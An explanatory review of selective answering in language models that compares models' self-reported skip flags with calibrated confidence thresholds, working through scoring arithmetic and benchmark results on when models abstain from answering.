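# Can a language model's own skip flag support selective answering, and why do models rarely abstain when asked?

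## Skip flags, thresholds and how selective answering is scored

Selective answering means having a system answer some questions and withhold answers to others, so that the answers it gives are more reliable. A question-answering system built on a large language model can do this by returning the answers that are likely to be right and, for the rest, returning "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. This makes sense wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

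The idea predates language models. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 and 1970 papers on pattern recognition, where it is called the reject option. A classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, may decline to assign a class. The 1970 paper gave the optimum rule for rejecting and described how errors trade off against rejections. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known, which in practice they never are. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the problem for systems that learn from examples and defined the two quantities that most later work reports, coverage and the risk on accepted inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the method to modern image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers now use the same definitions almost unchanged for language models,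 as Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) do in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*.

All of this work divides a selective system into a part that produces an answer and a selector that releases or withholds it. When a language model produces the answers, the builder still has to choose a selector.

### One question, two selectors

The easiest selector to set up is the model itself, which can output a skip flag, a yes-or-no mark of whether a question should be left unanswered. The flag requires one extra field in the requested output and no labelled data.

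The usual alternative to a skip flag is a threshold on a confidence score, which is a graded estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The system withholds every answer that scores below the threshold. The score may be a number the model states when asked (verbal confidence), the probability the model puts on the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct (P(True)), or the output of a separate statistical model. Someone has to choose the threshold, normally using a calibration set of labelled questions kept aside for this.

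Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, followed one question through both selectors. Their benchmark consists of simulated people, each described by five records that distort the facts in different ways. The question was what share of a 34-year-old accountant's meals in the past month had been home-cooked, with the options under 40%, 40 to 69%, and 70% or more. In the simulation, 52 of 92 meals (56.5%) were home-cooked, so the middle bracket was correct. A long-term profile pointed to that bracket. A planner, a daily self-report and a payment log pointed to the top one, and a device log contained nothing about food.

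The correct answer to this question was the middle bracket. A statistical model, which had learned from labelled examples how each record tends to mislead, picked that bracket. Its confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of its top two choices. The gap was 0.30, below the threshold of 0.39 fitted on the calibration set, so the system withheld the answer. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read the five records as plain text and also picked the middle bracket, but it set a field called "would_skip" to true, so that system withheld its answer too.

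The two results look alike, but the gap is a number, so the builder can adjust its threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.29 would release this answer and every other answer whose gap lies between 0.29 and 0.39, and the builder can check on labelled questions whether the extra correct answers are worth the extra errors. Yang and colleagues point out that the flag comes with no continuous score to calibrate afterwards, so the builder has to change the request or the model to alter which questions are skipped.

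### Reasons to withhold an answer

Language models decline questions for largely unrelated reasons. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts these reasons by whether the obstacle lies in the query, in human values or in the model's knowledge. A query may have no answer in the material supplied, as when a user asks for a shop's closing time and the documents never mention it. An answer may be unsafe to give even if it is accurate. A question may also have a definite answer that the model is likely to get wrong.

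For a skip flag, selective answering concerns only answerable questions that the model is likely to get wrong. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, draws the same boundary and tests only on questions with a verifiable answer. This restriction lets a tester compare each skip with the answer the model would otherwise have given, to judge whether the skip was right. That comparison is meaningless for a safety refusal, which may be proper even when the answer would have been accurate. A benchmark that pools skips with safety refusals can therefore give a high abstention score to a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests but still guesses whenever it is asked for an obscure date.

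Some questions that seem unanswerable are only hard. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the true answer to 6.8% of questions appeared in none of the five records. The statistical model still got 36% to 54% of these right, depending on how it received the records' contents, because it had learned how a distorted entry maps back to the facts.

### Scoring a flag on 100 questions

Suppose a model has to answer 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, so its answer-only accuracy is 70%. It also raises its skip flag on 20 of the questions. Its answers to those 20 are forced answers, which the tester records but the system would not show to anyone. Of the 20, 12 are wrong and 8 are right. The system therefore releases 80 answers, 62 right and 18 wrong.

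Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, here 80%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, here 62 out of 80, or 77.5%. Selective risk is one minus selective accuracy, or 22.5%.

The tester needs all 100 answers to judge the flag itself. Error capture is the share of would-be wrong answers that the system withholds, 12 out of 30, or 40%. Correct-answer retention is the share of would-be right answers that it still gives, 62 out of 70, or 88.6%. Zong and colleagues add the two and subtract one, which gives 0.29 here, a measure known as Youden's J. It equals the rate at which the flag goes on for wrong answers (40%) minus the rate at which it goes on for right ones (11.4%). A perfect flag scores 1, and a flag that goes on at the same rate for right and wrong answers scores 0.

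The table compares this flag, A, with two others on the same 100 answers. Flag B is on for 20 questions picked at random, and flag C is on for 80.

| | Flag A | Flag B | Flag C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped, would have been wrong | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| Skipped, would have been right | 8 | 14 | 53 |
| Answered, right | 62 | 56 | 17 |
| Answered, wrong | 18 | 24 | 3 |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Selective accuracy | 77.5% | 70% | 85% |
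| Selective risk | 22.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Error capture | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Correct-answer retention | 88.6% | 80% | 24.3% |
| Capture plus retention minus one | 0.29 | 0 | 0.14 |

Flag B carries no information, yet it cuts the number of wrong answers reaching the user from 30 to 24, because any policy that answers fewer questions reduces wrong answers. This is why *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which compares eleven models, reports wrong answers as a share of both all questions and answered questions, and states that accuracy must be read together with coverage.

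Flag C has the highest selective accuracy of the three, but it discards 53 of the 70 right answers. High selective accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good skipping. For one model with a fixed set of forced answers, selective accuracy exceeds answer-only accuracy exactly when capture plus retention exceeds one, so a rise does mean that the flag marks a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. A higher selective accuracy doesn't show even this when comparing two models, or two prompts that change the answers themselves. A better-informed model with an answer-only accuracy of 80% could skip at random and still beat flag A's selective accuracy of 77.5%.

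The combined score alone can't distinguish a flag that never goes on from the random flag B, which goes on for the wrong questions. A flag that never goes on has an error capture of 0 and a retention of 100%, so it scores 0, as B does. Its coverage is 100%, while B's is 80%, so a tester should always report coverage next to the combined score.

A model can also skip about the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to decide before attempting a mathematics problem whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions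 were correct, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem. These percentages imply that it handed over about 41% of the problems it could not solve and kept about 88% of those it could, which is very close to flag A.

This arithmetic requires the forced answers. Suppose the tester of flag A had recorded only what users see, which is 80 answers, 62 of them right, and 20 blanks. If all 20 blanks would have been wrong, the flag captured 20 of 38 errors and lost no right answers, for a combined score of 0.53. If all 20 would have been right, it captured no errors and lost nearly a quarter of the right answers, for a score of −0.24. Coverage and selective accuracy are the same in both cases. A tester can get the missing answers by requesting an answer and a flag together or, as Zong and colleagues do, by asking for a best guess after each skip.

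### When a skip is worth more than an answer

Whether flag A or flag C is the better one depends on what a mistake costs. A simple scoring rule makes that explicit. Let a right answer earn 1 − t points, a wrong answer −t and a skip 0, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the builder picks. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

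Skipping scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85, so a system should answer only when it is more than 85% likely to be right. At t = 0, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, a mistake scores 0, so a guess never scores lower than a skip.

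The same rule can be written in other forms. Adding t to every score gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for a skip. Dividing the original scores by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a skip and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With this penalty, a threshold of 0.5 deducts 1 point, 0.75 deducts 3 and 0.8 deducts 4. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests how open models respond to such rules, presents them to the models in both forms. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for an abstention, which implicitly sets t at 0.5.

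Applied to the 100 questions, the rule gives flag A a total of 62 − 80t points, flag C 17 − 20t, and a system that answers everything 70 − 100t. Lowering t from 0.65 to 0.5 raises flag A's total from 10 points to 22, compared with 20 for answering everything and 7 for flag C at t = 0.5. At t = 0.8, flag C earns 1 point, flag A loses 2, and answering everything loses 10. Flag A beats answering everything once t passes 0.4, because 40% of the answers it withholds are right. A system earns a positive total only if its selective accuracy is above t, so at t = 0.8 flag A, with 77.5%, scores worse than answering nothing. Flag C is the best one to deploy at that threshold, even though its combined score is half of flag A's.

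Chow's rule is the same rule expressed in terms of losses. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe it as abstaining whenever the expected loss from predicting exceeds a fixed loss for rejecting. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ε, the classifier should answer only when p is above 1 − ε.

Builders often cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that may disengage itself, where it is hard to say how many needless disengagements are as bad as one crash. Builders in that position may prefer to fix the highest selective risk they can accept and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow solved a version with a limit on the abstention rate in 1957. Franc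 and colleagues proved that all these formulations lead to the same kind of selector, which ranks inputs by expected loss and cuts the ranking at some point, with a coin toss for ties at the cut where needed. Only the position of the cut differs. Finding it from a limited number of labelled questions, with a statistical guarantee, is a separate problem.

### Calibration and ranking quality

The cost rule compares p with t, but the system has only a confidence score to use in place of p. That score can be a poor substitute in two separate ways.

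Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The word also refers to the fitting step that produces this agreement. Ranking quality is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. This score is perfectly calibrated, but it has no ranking quality and is useless for selection, since any threshold either releases every answer or withholds every answer.

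In the opposite case, the score ranks the answers perfectly but its values are badly inflated. Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, it is 0.99 for each of the 70 right answers and 0.95 for each of the 30 wrong ones. A builder who took the scores literally and set the threshold at 0.75 would release all 30 mistakes. A builder with a calibration set would see that every answer scored 0.95 is wrong, set the threshold at 0.97, and have a perfect selector. A threshold chosen on labelled data can therefore make up for poor calibration, which is why Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a score rank answers coherently. Labelled data cannot help with the constant score of 0.6, because no threshold can separate answers that all have the same score.

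Ranking quality is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Calibration is measured separately, for example by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It reflects both ranking quality and calibration, so Terven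 and colleagues warn against reading a better Brier score as proof of better calibration.

Even a well-calibrated model must discard many right answers to reach a low error rate if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the studies they reviewed, some of which tested models as old as GPT-4, AUROCs for factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

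A skip flag can also be placed on this scale by treating it as a score with two values. Its AUROC is then (1 + combined score) / 2, which gives 0.64 for flag A, 0.5 for flag B and 0.57 for flag C. Comparing these figures directly with the AUROC of a graded score is a little unfair to the flag, because a two-valued score produces many ties. A fairer test sets the threshold on the graded score so that it skips as many questions as the flag does, then compares how many errors each withheld.

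## A direct test: four models' skip flags against calibrated thresholds

The question about home-cooked meals comes from a test of 8,640 questions that Yang and colleagues published in May 2026. They gave four language models the same request and recorded a forced answer and a skip flag for every question. They also tested several statistical methods with fitted thresholds on the same questions. Three of the models skipped fewer than 2% of the questions. The fourth, GPT-5.4, skipped 7.7% in the basic version of the test, which raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points. The statistical method with the most accurate answers skipped 21.7%, which raised its accuracy by five points.

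### The simulated people and their records

Real personal records rarely come with a verified account of what the person did, so Yang and colleagues simulated both. Their program generated 480 people, each with a 30-day history of meals, sleep, work, exercise and social events, and derived five records from each history. They repeated this with four random seeds.

The long-term profile describes habits from early in the month and becomes outdated if they change. The plans in the planner are optimistic. The daily self-report overstates sleep, healthy eating and exercise, and understates work and social life. The log of payments and timesheets is the most accurate source where it has entries, but it has gaps. The device log is missing whole days and about half of the work sessions. A third of the people keep stable habits, a third change their habits during the month, and a third describe themselves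 in ways that don't match their behavior.

The 18 question templates offer three or four options each. Some ask for a count, such as the number of nights with at least seven hours of sleep. Others ask whether weekend work matched the profile, or whether someone worked on days when the timesheet is blank. A fixed rule computes the correct answer from the simulated history, and in some templates the rule also uses what a record contains. Picking options at random gets 30.1% right, and always giving the most common answer to each question gets 57.1%.

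For each seed, the researchers used 216 people for training, 48 for checks during development, 96 for calibration and 120 for the final test. Four test groups of 120 people, with 18 questions per person, make up the 8,640.

### The request to the models

Each call to a model covered one person and all 18 questions. The model received the five records as a single text document, with instructions to consider every relevant section and not to assume any source was correct. Where the sources disagreed, it was to judge which answer was most likely true. It had to pick exactly one of the listed options, even if the evidence was ambiguous.

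For each question, the instructions then asked for a separate decision on whether the model, given the option, would abstain because the evidence was too conflicting or insufficient for a confident judgment. The model recorded this decision as true or false in the "would_skip" field next to the answer. The output had to be a single structured object with no other text.

The skip in this request is hypothetical, since the model has to answer anyway. The instructions don't specify a penalty for a wrong answer, credit for a skip, or how many skips would be reasonable. They also base the skip on the state of the evidence, which isn't quite the same as the chance of being wrong, because a model may rate the evidence as sufficient and still answer from the wrong record.

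GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 generated an average of about 45,600 tokens (short units of text) per call, and Gemini averaged about 11,600. The other two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, have publicly available weights. They generated fewer than 500 tokens per call, which leaves room for little more than the 18 answers and flags.

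Yang and colleagues ran every model a second time with hints that described in words the usual bias of each record and suggested how to work out each answer. They did not change the skip instruction.

### The statistical rival

The rival methods start from a simplified version of the records. For each question, GPT-5.4 reduces each record to one answer option, or a blank if the record contains nothing relevant, without weighing the records against each other. A separate method then combines the five entries, a step called fusion.

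The most accurate of these methods is a form of naive Bayes, a standard technique for combining several pieces of evidence into one probability. It learns from the training people, whose correct answers it has, how often each record shows each option when a given answer is true. For a new person, it scores every possible answer v as

score(v) = P(v) × P(entry 1 | v) × P(entry 2 | v) × …

Here P(v) is how common the answer v is, and each other term is the probability of a record's actual entry if v were true. Blank entries contribute no term. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores converts it to a probability.

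Some made-up figures for the home-cooking question show how this works. Suppose that 20% of people belong in the bottom bracket, 50% in the middle and 30% in the top. The self-report shows the top bracket for 10% of people who belong in the bottom one, 50% of those in the middle and 90% of those in the top. The profile shows the middle bracket for 30%, 70% and 30% of the same groups. A new person's self-report shows the top bracket and the profile shows the middle. The scores are then

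- bottom: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006
- middle: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175
- top: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081

The middle bracket gets a probability of 67% and the top one 31%. The method picks the middle bracket because a self-report in the top bracket is weak evidence when so many people exaggerate. But the gap between the two probabilities is only 0.36, so a system using the earlier example's threshold of 0.39 would withhold the answer.

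The full method also learns separate error patterns for people with stable habits, changing habits and inaccurate self-descriptions, then estimates from a new person's records which group that person resembles. It never receives a test person's true group.

### Choosing the threshold with F0.5

Yang and colleagues tried different thresholds on the 96 calibration people and kept the one with the highest F0.5. This measure combines selective accuracy, P, with correct-answer retention, R:

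F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

A system that answers almost nothing scores close to zero because its retention is close to zero. The 0.5 in F0.5 gives selective accuracy more weight than retention, and the researchers chose it because they regard wrong answers as worse than abstentions. On the 100 questions used earlier to compare flags, flag A scores 0.79, answering everything scores 0.74, and flag C, which skips 80 questions, scores 0.57.

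F0.5 implicitly penalizes mistakes. When accuracy is pooled over all questions, the formula simplifies to 1.25 times the number of right answers released, divided by the number of answers released plus a quarter of all the right answers available. Releasing one more answer raises this ratio only if the answer's chance of being right is above 0.8 × F0.5. The fusion method reached an F0.5 of 0.849 on the test people, so its threshold amounts to releasing answers that are more than about 68% likely to be right. The same procedure would set a lower threshold for a system with worse answers, even if its mistakes did just as much harm. A builder who knows how much harm a mistake does would do better to set the threshold from that.

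### Coverage and accuracy

The table gives the results for the fusion method and for each model with and without hints. All figures are percentages.

| | Answer-only accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion with threshold | 80.3 | 78.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 92.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with hints | 69.7 | 95.4 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 98.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints | 70.0 | 99.2 | 70.4 |
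| Qwen3-235B | 42.1 | 99.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-235B with hints | 48.0 | 98.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.1 | 100 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with hints | 56.9 | 100 | 56.9 |

The weakest models had the most reason to skip. DeepSeek never used its skip flag, although its answers were slightly less accurate than always giving the most common option. Qwen3 did far worse than that baseline and still released about 99% of its answers. High accuracy can't explain these low skip rates, and in Gemini's case, neither can a lack of reasoning.

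Hints improved every model's answers, but with them GPT-5.4 skipped only 4.6% of the questions. On the question about the accountant's meals, for example, GPT-5.4 switched from the correct middle bracket to the wrong top one when given hints, and it no longer raised the skip flag.

### How many errors each selector captured

Yang and colleagues don't report error capture, but it can be estimated from their figures. Without hints, GPT-5.4 releases answers to 92.3 of every 100 questions, and 70.3% of those are right, which makes 64.9 right answers. Its forced answers are right on 68.6 of the 100. So among the 7.7 skipped questions, about 3.7 forced answers would have been right and 4.0 wrong. The same steps give the figures for the fusion method.

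| Approximate figures per 100 questions | GPT-5.4's flag | Fusion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped, would have been wrong | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Skipped, would have been right | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Answered, right | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| Answered, wrong | 27.4 | 11.5 |
| Share of skips that would have been wrong | 52% | 38% |
| Error capture | 13% | 42% |
| Correct-answer retention | 95% | 83% |
| Capture plus retention minus one | 0.07 | 0.25 |

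These figures are approximate because the paper averages in two ways. It calculates coverage over all questions pooled together, but selective accuracy as the mean of 18 accuracies, one for each template. The paper also breaks down the fusion results by question type and group of people, and adding up those cells puts the threshold's error capture nearer 49% than 42%. For GPT-5.4, a similar calculation for the people who changed their habits gives about 12%, so the estimate of 13% looks sound.

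GPT-5.4's skip flag was better than random at picking out wrong answers. About 52% of the answers the model skipped would have been wrong, compared with 31% of all its answers. It flagged about 13% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, whereas a random flag with the same skip rate would have flagged 7.7% of each.

But GPT-5.4 raised the flag too rarely for this to matter much. It skipped 7.7% of the questions, so even if every skipped answer had been wrong, it would have caught only a quarter of the errors. To catch 42%, as the fusion method did, it would have had to skip about 25% of the questions, assuming the same share of skipped answers were wrong. That share would probably fall as the model skipped questions it doubted less.

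Wrong answers make up 38% of the fusion method's skips, against 52% of GPT-5.4's. This lower share doesn't mean that the fusion method's threshold selects worse, because the method has fewer errors to find (only 20% of its forced answers are wrong) and skips far more questions. The two systems release about the same number of right answers per 100 questions, 65 and 67, but GPT-5.4 also releases 27 wrong ones, while the fusion method releases 12.

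### Better answers, fewer skips

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with worked examples, using one of the four seeds. The prompt for each question included the full records of three people from the training set, with their correct answers. None of the examples showed a skip. Answer-only accuracy rose from 68.9% to 75.4%, the best result for any model that read the records as text.

The model skipped 2.6% of this seed's 2,160 test questions, or about 56, and would have answered 46.4% of those (about 26) correctly. The other 30 or so skips covered roughly 6% of its errors. Selective accuracy was 76.1%, only 0.7 points above answer-only accuracy.

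The skipped answers were again wrong much more often, about 54% of the time compared with 25% for all answers. So the flag still helped identify wrong answers with the examples in place, but the model used it even less. In this run, the model also received one question per call instead of 18. If the long batch had kept the model from using the flag, the skip rate should have risen. But the examples changed at the same time, so the run can't rule out an effect of batching.

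### The questions GPT-5.4 flagged

The low skip rate is the larger fault, but the breakdown by question type suggests that GPT-5.4 also chose poorly which questions to skip. For the people who changed their habits, it most often skipped questions about which factor went along with an outcome, such as whether late nights tended to follow long work days. It skipped 14% of these, although it got 83% of them right. It skipped only 1% of the questions that depend on interpreting a missing entry, where it got 66% right.

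The hardest questions ask about motives, such as whether someone's exercise was deliberate or part of getting around. GPT-5.4 got 40.0% of these right and flagged 9% to skip. It got 39.5% of the rest right, so the flag didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On the same questions about the same people, the fusion method skipped about half, and its accuracy rose from 66.6% on all the questions to 77.2% on those it answered. GPT-5.4 skipped only about 30 questions, so the lack of benefit could be due to chance, but its low skip rate on such hard questions is less likely to be due to chance.

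The skip flag also didn't narrow the accuracy gap between people with misleading self-descriptions and people with stable habits. When GPT-5.4 was forced to answer every question, it was 8.5 points less accurate for the people with misleading self-descriptions. Among the answers it didn't flag, the gap was 8.9 points. For the fusion method, the calibrated threshold cut the gap from 5.1 points to 1.5.

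Gemini with hints is the clearest case. One question template asks whether someone's social activity changed over the month, and another asks whether their eating departed from the profile. For people with misleading self-descriptions, Gemini skipped none of the 320 questions from these templates and got 40% right. The fusion method had an answer-only accuracy of 76.2% on the same questions. It skipped 36% of them and got 84.9% of the rest right.

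### Other differences between the two systems

The fusion method and GPT-5.4 differ in much more than how they skip, most obviously in the quality of their answers. The fusion method releases about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, nearly 12 because it makes fewer mistakes and only about 4 because it withholds more of them. F0.5 doesn't separate these two effects. As a percentage, F0.5 on the test questions is 84.9 for the fusion method and 74.1 for GPT-5.4. If neither had skipped any questions, the scores would have been about 83.6 and 73.2, so nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in answer quality.

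Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gap in error capture, though. Abductive bias fusion, another statistical method, had an answer-only accuracy of 72.0%, not far above GPT-5.4's. It scores each option by how well it fits the records, partly after correcting them for biases the researchers specified by hand. It skips if the best score is low or the runner-up is close. With thresholds chosen by F0.5, it skipped 38% of the questions and reached a selective accuracy of 83.0%. By the same approximate arithmetic, it captured about 62% of its errors and kept about 71% of its right answers, for a combined score of 0.34, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.4. This is the study's most useful comparison for someone choosing a selector, because the two systems make similar numbers of mistakes before skipping.

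Both statistical methods had labelled data that the models lacked. For each seed, the 216 training people supplied 3,888 correct answers and the 96 calibration people another 1,728. A builder may have far less. Fewer training people would be enough to predict the answers, at least in this simulation. When the researchers took the entries directly from the underlying data, the main fusion method was 80.9% accurate with 50 training people and 82.3% with all 216. They didn't report how few calibration people the threshold needs.

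The training data help with more than skipping. When GPT-5.4 received the same simplified entries as the fusion method, its accuracy was still only 71.4%, against 80.3% for the fusion method. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from deciding which record to trust, which the fusion method had learned from labelled people. Giving GPT-5.4 a written description of each record's bias raised its accuracy by just 1.1 points.

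Yang and colleagues call their result a comparison of interfaces because they didn't ask the models for confidence scores, which a threshold would require. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could have ranked its answers well if asked for a score. Testing a flag and a threshold on the same model would separate the effect of the selector from that of the answers. Terven and colleagues come closer to this when they compare selectors with calibrated baselines. Yang and colleagues also used only one wording of the skip instruction, so their results can't distinguish a general tendency of the models from an effect of that wording.

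The simulation favors a method that learns error patterns, because each record distorts the facts in much the same way for everyone in a group, and a table of past errors can capture that. Real people may have their own biases, change devices or report falsely on purpose. The researchers tested some departures from the training conditions by altering the strength of the distortions and the amount of missing data without retraining. The fusion method's answers were on average 1.6 points less accurate than those of a retrained version, and 3.8 points less accurate in the worst case. That test covered only answers. In a separate test, they replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini as the model that converts the records, and the fusion method still had a selective accuracy of 83.1% at 79.3% coverage. Both tests stayed within the simulation and used the same 18 templates.

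The skip rates also apply only to the models tested, which were released between July 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes Astra as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a later benchmark on conflicting personal records, doesn't update the skip rates because it tests conflicts that the records can't settle. A good response to these conflicts may be to keep several possibilities open or ask the user for more information.

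## Why models rarely raise the flag

In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 skipped 7.7% of the questions and the other three models skipped fewer than 2%, although the models got 31% to 58% wrong when forced to answer. Four explanations could account for these low skip rates. Which one is right matters to a builder because new wording can fix only some of these causes.

### Four explanations and what they predict

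A model may have no usable signal of its own uncertainty. If so, any confidence score from the model should rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. A different prompt might make the model skip more often, but it would skip right and wrong answers at the same rate.

A model may have a useful internal signal of confidence but apply a lax cut-off, so that it skips only when its confidence is very low. If so, its confidence scores should separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, and the few answers it skips should be wrong much more often than the rest.

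Models may rarely raise the flag because the wording of the request makes skipping look pointless. Yang and colleagues required an answer to every question and asked only whether the model would have skipped it if it could. If that wording is the cause, the same model should skip far more often when it can skip instead of answering, or when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer.

Training and grading may have rewarded answering over skipping. If so, the skip rate should change between stages of training, and a model that was rewarded for skipping during training should skip more under the same prompt.

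Several of these explanations can be true at once. Training that rewards answers can make a cut-off lax, and a prompt may then tighten it. A complete lack of signal is harder to combine with the other explanations, and GPT-5.4's results are evidence against it for that model, since the answers it skipped were wrong more often than its other answers.

### Giving the models a real option to skip

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model skip a question when the skip replaces the answer. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They made each one multiple-choice, with a correct option, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar wrong one and an unrelated one. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated option was "Golden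 Gate".

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability each model put on its chosen option and rescaled it to match observed accuracy more closely, using 1,000 other questions. On the test questions, this calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.70 for Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. (The paper also gives higher figures, such as 0.90 for GPT-4o, when describing calibration.) All four models therefore had a modest signal of their uncertainty.

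Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions, about seven times GPT-5.4's skip rate in Yang and colleagues' test. It answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, for a selective accuracy of 69.1%. Abstaining on more than half of the questions raised its accuracy by 5.4 points.

The gain was small because GPT-4o could have answered most of the skipped questions correctly. It got 637 of the 1,000 questions right in Phase 1 and 300 right in Phase 2. If its answers did not change between the phases, it skipped the other 337, which were 60% of its 566 skips. If it had skipped 566 questions at random, it would have been able to answer about 64% of them. The 60% is an estimate because some answers did change. GPT-4o's Phase 1 choice was still its most probable real answer in Phase 2 on 82% of the questions.

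The same arithmetic applies to the other models. The cut-off in the last row is the calibrated confidence at which a model was equally likely to skip or answer.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only accuracy | 63.7% | 55.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Questions skipped | 56.6% | 27.2% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Selective accuracy | 69.1% | 57.1% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
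| Share of skips that would have been right | 60% | 50% | 66% | 59% |
| Error capture | 63% | 31% | 87% | 53% |
| Correct-answer retention | 47% | 75% | 20% | 61% |
| Capture plus retention minus one | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Implicit cut-off | 77% | 38% | 74% | 68% |

The selective accuracies here are calculated from the paper's counts of right, wrong and skipped answers. The paper reports slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match those counts.

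These models mainly erred in which questions they skipped. Only Gemma may have skipped too few. DeepSeek withheld 87% of its errors by withholding nearly all its answers. GPT-5.4 had a similar combined score of 0.07 in Yang and colleagues' test, but it skipped far fewer questions, and its skips were much more selective for wrong answers than GPT-4o's.

### Where the cut-off lies and why it works poorly

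To locate the cut-off, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to the skips:

P(skip) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × confidence))

The cut-off is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or skip, and b determines how sharply it switches from skipping to answering as confidence rises. The researchers also adjusted for question difficulty. GPT-4o's cut-off was about 77%. Under the scoring rule described earlier, that would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1, so the cut-off in this experiment was strict.

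The cut-off was also very gradual. With b at about 4.9, a 10-point increase in confidence near the cut-off lowered the chance of a skip by only about 12 points. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o would still skip about 27% of the questions where its confidence was 97%, and answer about 27% of those where it was 57%. A sharp threshold on the same score, set to skip the same number of questions, would have reached a selective accuracy of roughly 80%, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width.

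Confidence still predicted GPT-4o's skips much better than the alternatives the researchers tried: the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs), how closely text retrieved from Wikipedia matched the question, and numerical summaries of the question's wording. In a statistical model with all the predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other. But confidence alone accounted for only a modest part of the variation in skipping (pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over a constant skip rate).

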